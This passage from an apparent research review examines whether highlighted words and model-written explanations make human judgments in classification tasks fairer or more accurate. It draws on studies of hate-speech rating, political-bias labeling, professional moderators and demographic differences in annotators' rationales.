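By one common measure, highlighting gendered words made participants' decisions fairer. Without highlights, participants mistook female professors for teachers 41.3% of the time and male professors 21.9% of the time, a gap of about 19 points. Highlighting gendered words narrowed the gap to 9.7 points, while highlighting job-related words widened it. The gap narrowed because people who saw gendered words highlighted labeled more women as professors and more men as teachers, whatever their actual jobs. They therefore misclassified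 fewer female professors but more male professors. If the classifier had used gendered words but made few stereotyped errors, the same reaction could have created a gap.

Highlights may also add little when people can read the whole text. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed an earlier study of sentiment classification and found that most types of explanation offered almost no useful information beyond what people already had. Explanations offered more in a study of deceptive texts, where signs of deception are harder to spot.

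Schoeffer and colleagues suggest telling decision makers directly about a system's measured bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested this with charts of an AI's ethnic bias and reports fairer parole decisions among 48 non-experts. Someone must measure a bias before it can be charted, so these charts can help people respond to a known bias but not discover a new one.

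### Good arguments for the wrong label

A written reason can do more than reveal a cue, because it argues for the label. In an early test of its effect on hate speech judgments, Han Wang and colleagues showed people the opposing GPT-3 explanations described earlier, for 100 tweets on which three earlier annotators had agreed or disagreed to varying degrees. A total of 2,400 people took part. Different groups rated the tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful) with no explanation, one explanation or both:

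| Tweet's label in the dataset | No explanation | Reasons it is hateful | Reasons it is not hateful | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hateful | 3.16 | 3.64 | 2.73 | 3.14 |
| Hateful | 3.96 | 3.94 | 3.57 | 3.97 |

Arguments for the wrong label moved the ratings in the wrong direction for both kinds of tweet. For tweets labeled not hateful, readers found the argument for the wrong label more persuasive than the argument for the right one (3.37 against 3.03 out of 5). Some of these tweets contained slurs, which made it harder for GPT-3 to defend them well.

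When GPT-3 reasoned step by step, its arguments for the wrong label no longer shifted the average ratings significantly. The researchers suspect that GPT-3 had to invent convoluted arguments, which readers found unsound.

The researchers also report that explanations led people to misjudge roughly 20% of the tweets. This figure is less reliable than the averages because it compares the majority label from three people who saw an explanation with that from three others who did not, and two such groups would sometimes disagree by chance. Showing both of the short explanations hardly changed the average ratings but still changed many majority labels, so chance disagreement probably accounts for part of the 20%.

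Showing people paired step-by-step explanations, one for each side, led to fewer misjudgments, but this works only if they read both. The pairs averaged 173 words, and 69 of 300 raters did not scroll to the end.

GPT-3 is now an old model, but more recent studies also find that explanations make people agree with a model whether or not it is right. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, asked 124 people to classify news snippets as left, center or right, first alone and then with a label and explanation from OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o matched the publisher's political rating for only about 42% of the snippets. Two annotators on the research team matched it for 90% and 82% of a sample.

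Seeing GPT-4o's label and explanation made participants more confident, whether or not the label matched the publisher's. Their odds of changing their answer were about three times as high with detailed explanations (82 words on average) as with brief ones (27 words), although the labels were about equally accurate in both cases. No group saw a label without an explanation, so the rise in confidence may have come partly from the label itself.

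Outside classification, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), people who saw a language model's explanations while labeling texts agreed more with its labels, and therefore with each other. Teams that label data often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of quality, but annotators who have all read the same model's explanations may agree only because those explanations persuaded them.

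Developers can train models to write explanations that lead readers to the right answer. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for telling AI-written text from human writing, and readers became more accurate, mainly on AI-written texts. But an explanation can improve readers' decisions without being faithful, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation.

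### Professional moderators

Professional moderators may be harder to mislead. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with the text of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tags on the relevant words. For example, tags on "immigrants are parasites" would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanizing comparison.

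Tags made the moderators 1.34 seconds (7.4%) faster per post, but the rule text made no difference. Most moderators said they looked at the rule text only when in doubt, while 60% used the tags consistently.

The researchers also planted errors in the explanations. One post in ten broke no rule but came with an explanation saying it did, and another one in ten was hateful but came with the wrong explanation. Accuracy did not change significantly on either kind of post. The harmless posts are closer to the GPT-3 study, because a moderator who believed the explanation would have chosen the wrong label.

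The moderators' experience may explain the contrast with the GPT-3 study, but the explanations also differed. People had written the tags, and a tag is less of an argument than a paragraph of prose. The study with moderators therefore does not show that they would resist a fluent reason from a current language model. It also did not compare posts about different groups, so it does not show whether explanations make moderation fairer. The small audit by Yifan Wang and colleagues did measure bias, and people's ratings matched the measured bias only moderately.

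### Whose reasons count as good ones

Researchers often judge a rationale's plausibility by comparing it with words that people have marked as evidence. This assumes that people mark roughly the same words. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) tested this in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* with 744 annotators in six equal groups, defined by age (under 36 or over 37) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or white). Each person labeled about ten texts from one of two sentiment datasets or a set of common-sense questions, and marked the words that supported each label.

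The groups marked different words even when all six agreed on the label. White annotators' choices were the most similar to those of other groups, and young Black annotators' choices were among the least similar, especially for sentiment.

The researchers then compared the marked words with rationales from 16 language models, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They scored the overlap with F1. If a person marked four words and two of them were among the model's top four, the score would be 0.5. On sentiment, the models generally agreed best with older annotators and with white annotators. On film reviews, however, they agreed better with young white annotators than with older ones. The common-sense questions showed no large differences between groups. Larger models chose better labels, but in most comparisons their rationales agreed less with people's.

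These differences are hard to interpret because agreement was low for everyone. With one of the two explanation methods, F1 averaged 0.29 across the models, and the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054. Annotators marked about 30% of the words, so words picked at random would also score around 0.3. The researchers matched the length of the model's rationale to each group's average, so a group that marked more words would get a higher score by chance. Some of the gap could therefore reflect how many words people marked rather than which ones.

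Disagreement between people is still a problem for audits because an auditing team drawn from one group could overlook a cue, such as a dialect spelling, that others would recognize. Jakobsen and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that models may be less robust for groups whose reasons they match poorly. The more recent *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) considers annotators' differing reasons in the evaluation of hate speech detectors.

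### Do fairer models give more plausible rationales?

If unfair models rely on bad cues, making a model fairer should bring its rationales closer to the reasons people give. Brandl and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa models that either predicted which of five medical occupations a person had from their biography or identified the human rights violation in a European court case. They tried five methods meant to make a model fairer and three that make it base its label on a selected passage.

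They measured fairness as the gap in F1 between men and women, or between cases against Eastern European states and cases against other states. For plausibility, they took as many of the model's top words as people had marked, and calculated what share of the marked words was among them. For the court cases they used whole paragraphs, and software had extracted the reference paragraphs. These are the results for the ordinary model and three of the eight alternatives:

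| Training method | Biographies: gender gap (points) | Biographies: match with reference | Court cases: gap between states (points) | Court cases: match with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0 | 52.0% | 0.2 | 48.8% |
| Penalty for overconfidence | 1.0 | 49.4% | 2.9 | 49.9% |
| Gender-neutral names and pronouns | 4.2 | 48.7% | – | – |
| Label from a selected passage | 1.7 | 45.7% | 0.6 | 57.1% |

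The penalty for overconfidence halved the gender gap, but the rationales matched people's choices slightly less well. On court cases, selecting a passage gave the best match but a slightly larger gap than ordinary training. Brandl and colleagues conclude that fairness and plausibility are independent. Their evidence shows that plausibility can't substitute for measuring fairness, but they could have missed a weak relationship because they compared only nine models on the biographies and eight on the court cases, and people had marked words in only 100 biographies.

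The model trained on gender-neutral text shows that the absence of gendered words doesn't make a model fair. It had the largest gender gap of the nine models, even though its internal representations contained less recoverable information about gender. A second classifier trained to predict gender from those representations was right 65.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for the ordinary model. Because the gender-neutral model's highlighted words could not include "she" or "Mrs", Schoeffer and colleagues' participants might well have rated it as fairer than the ordinary model.
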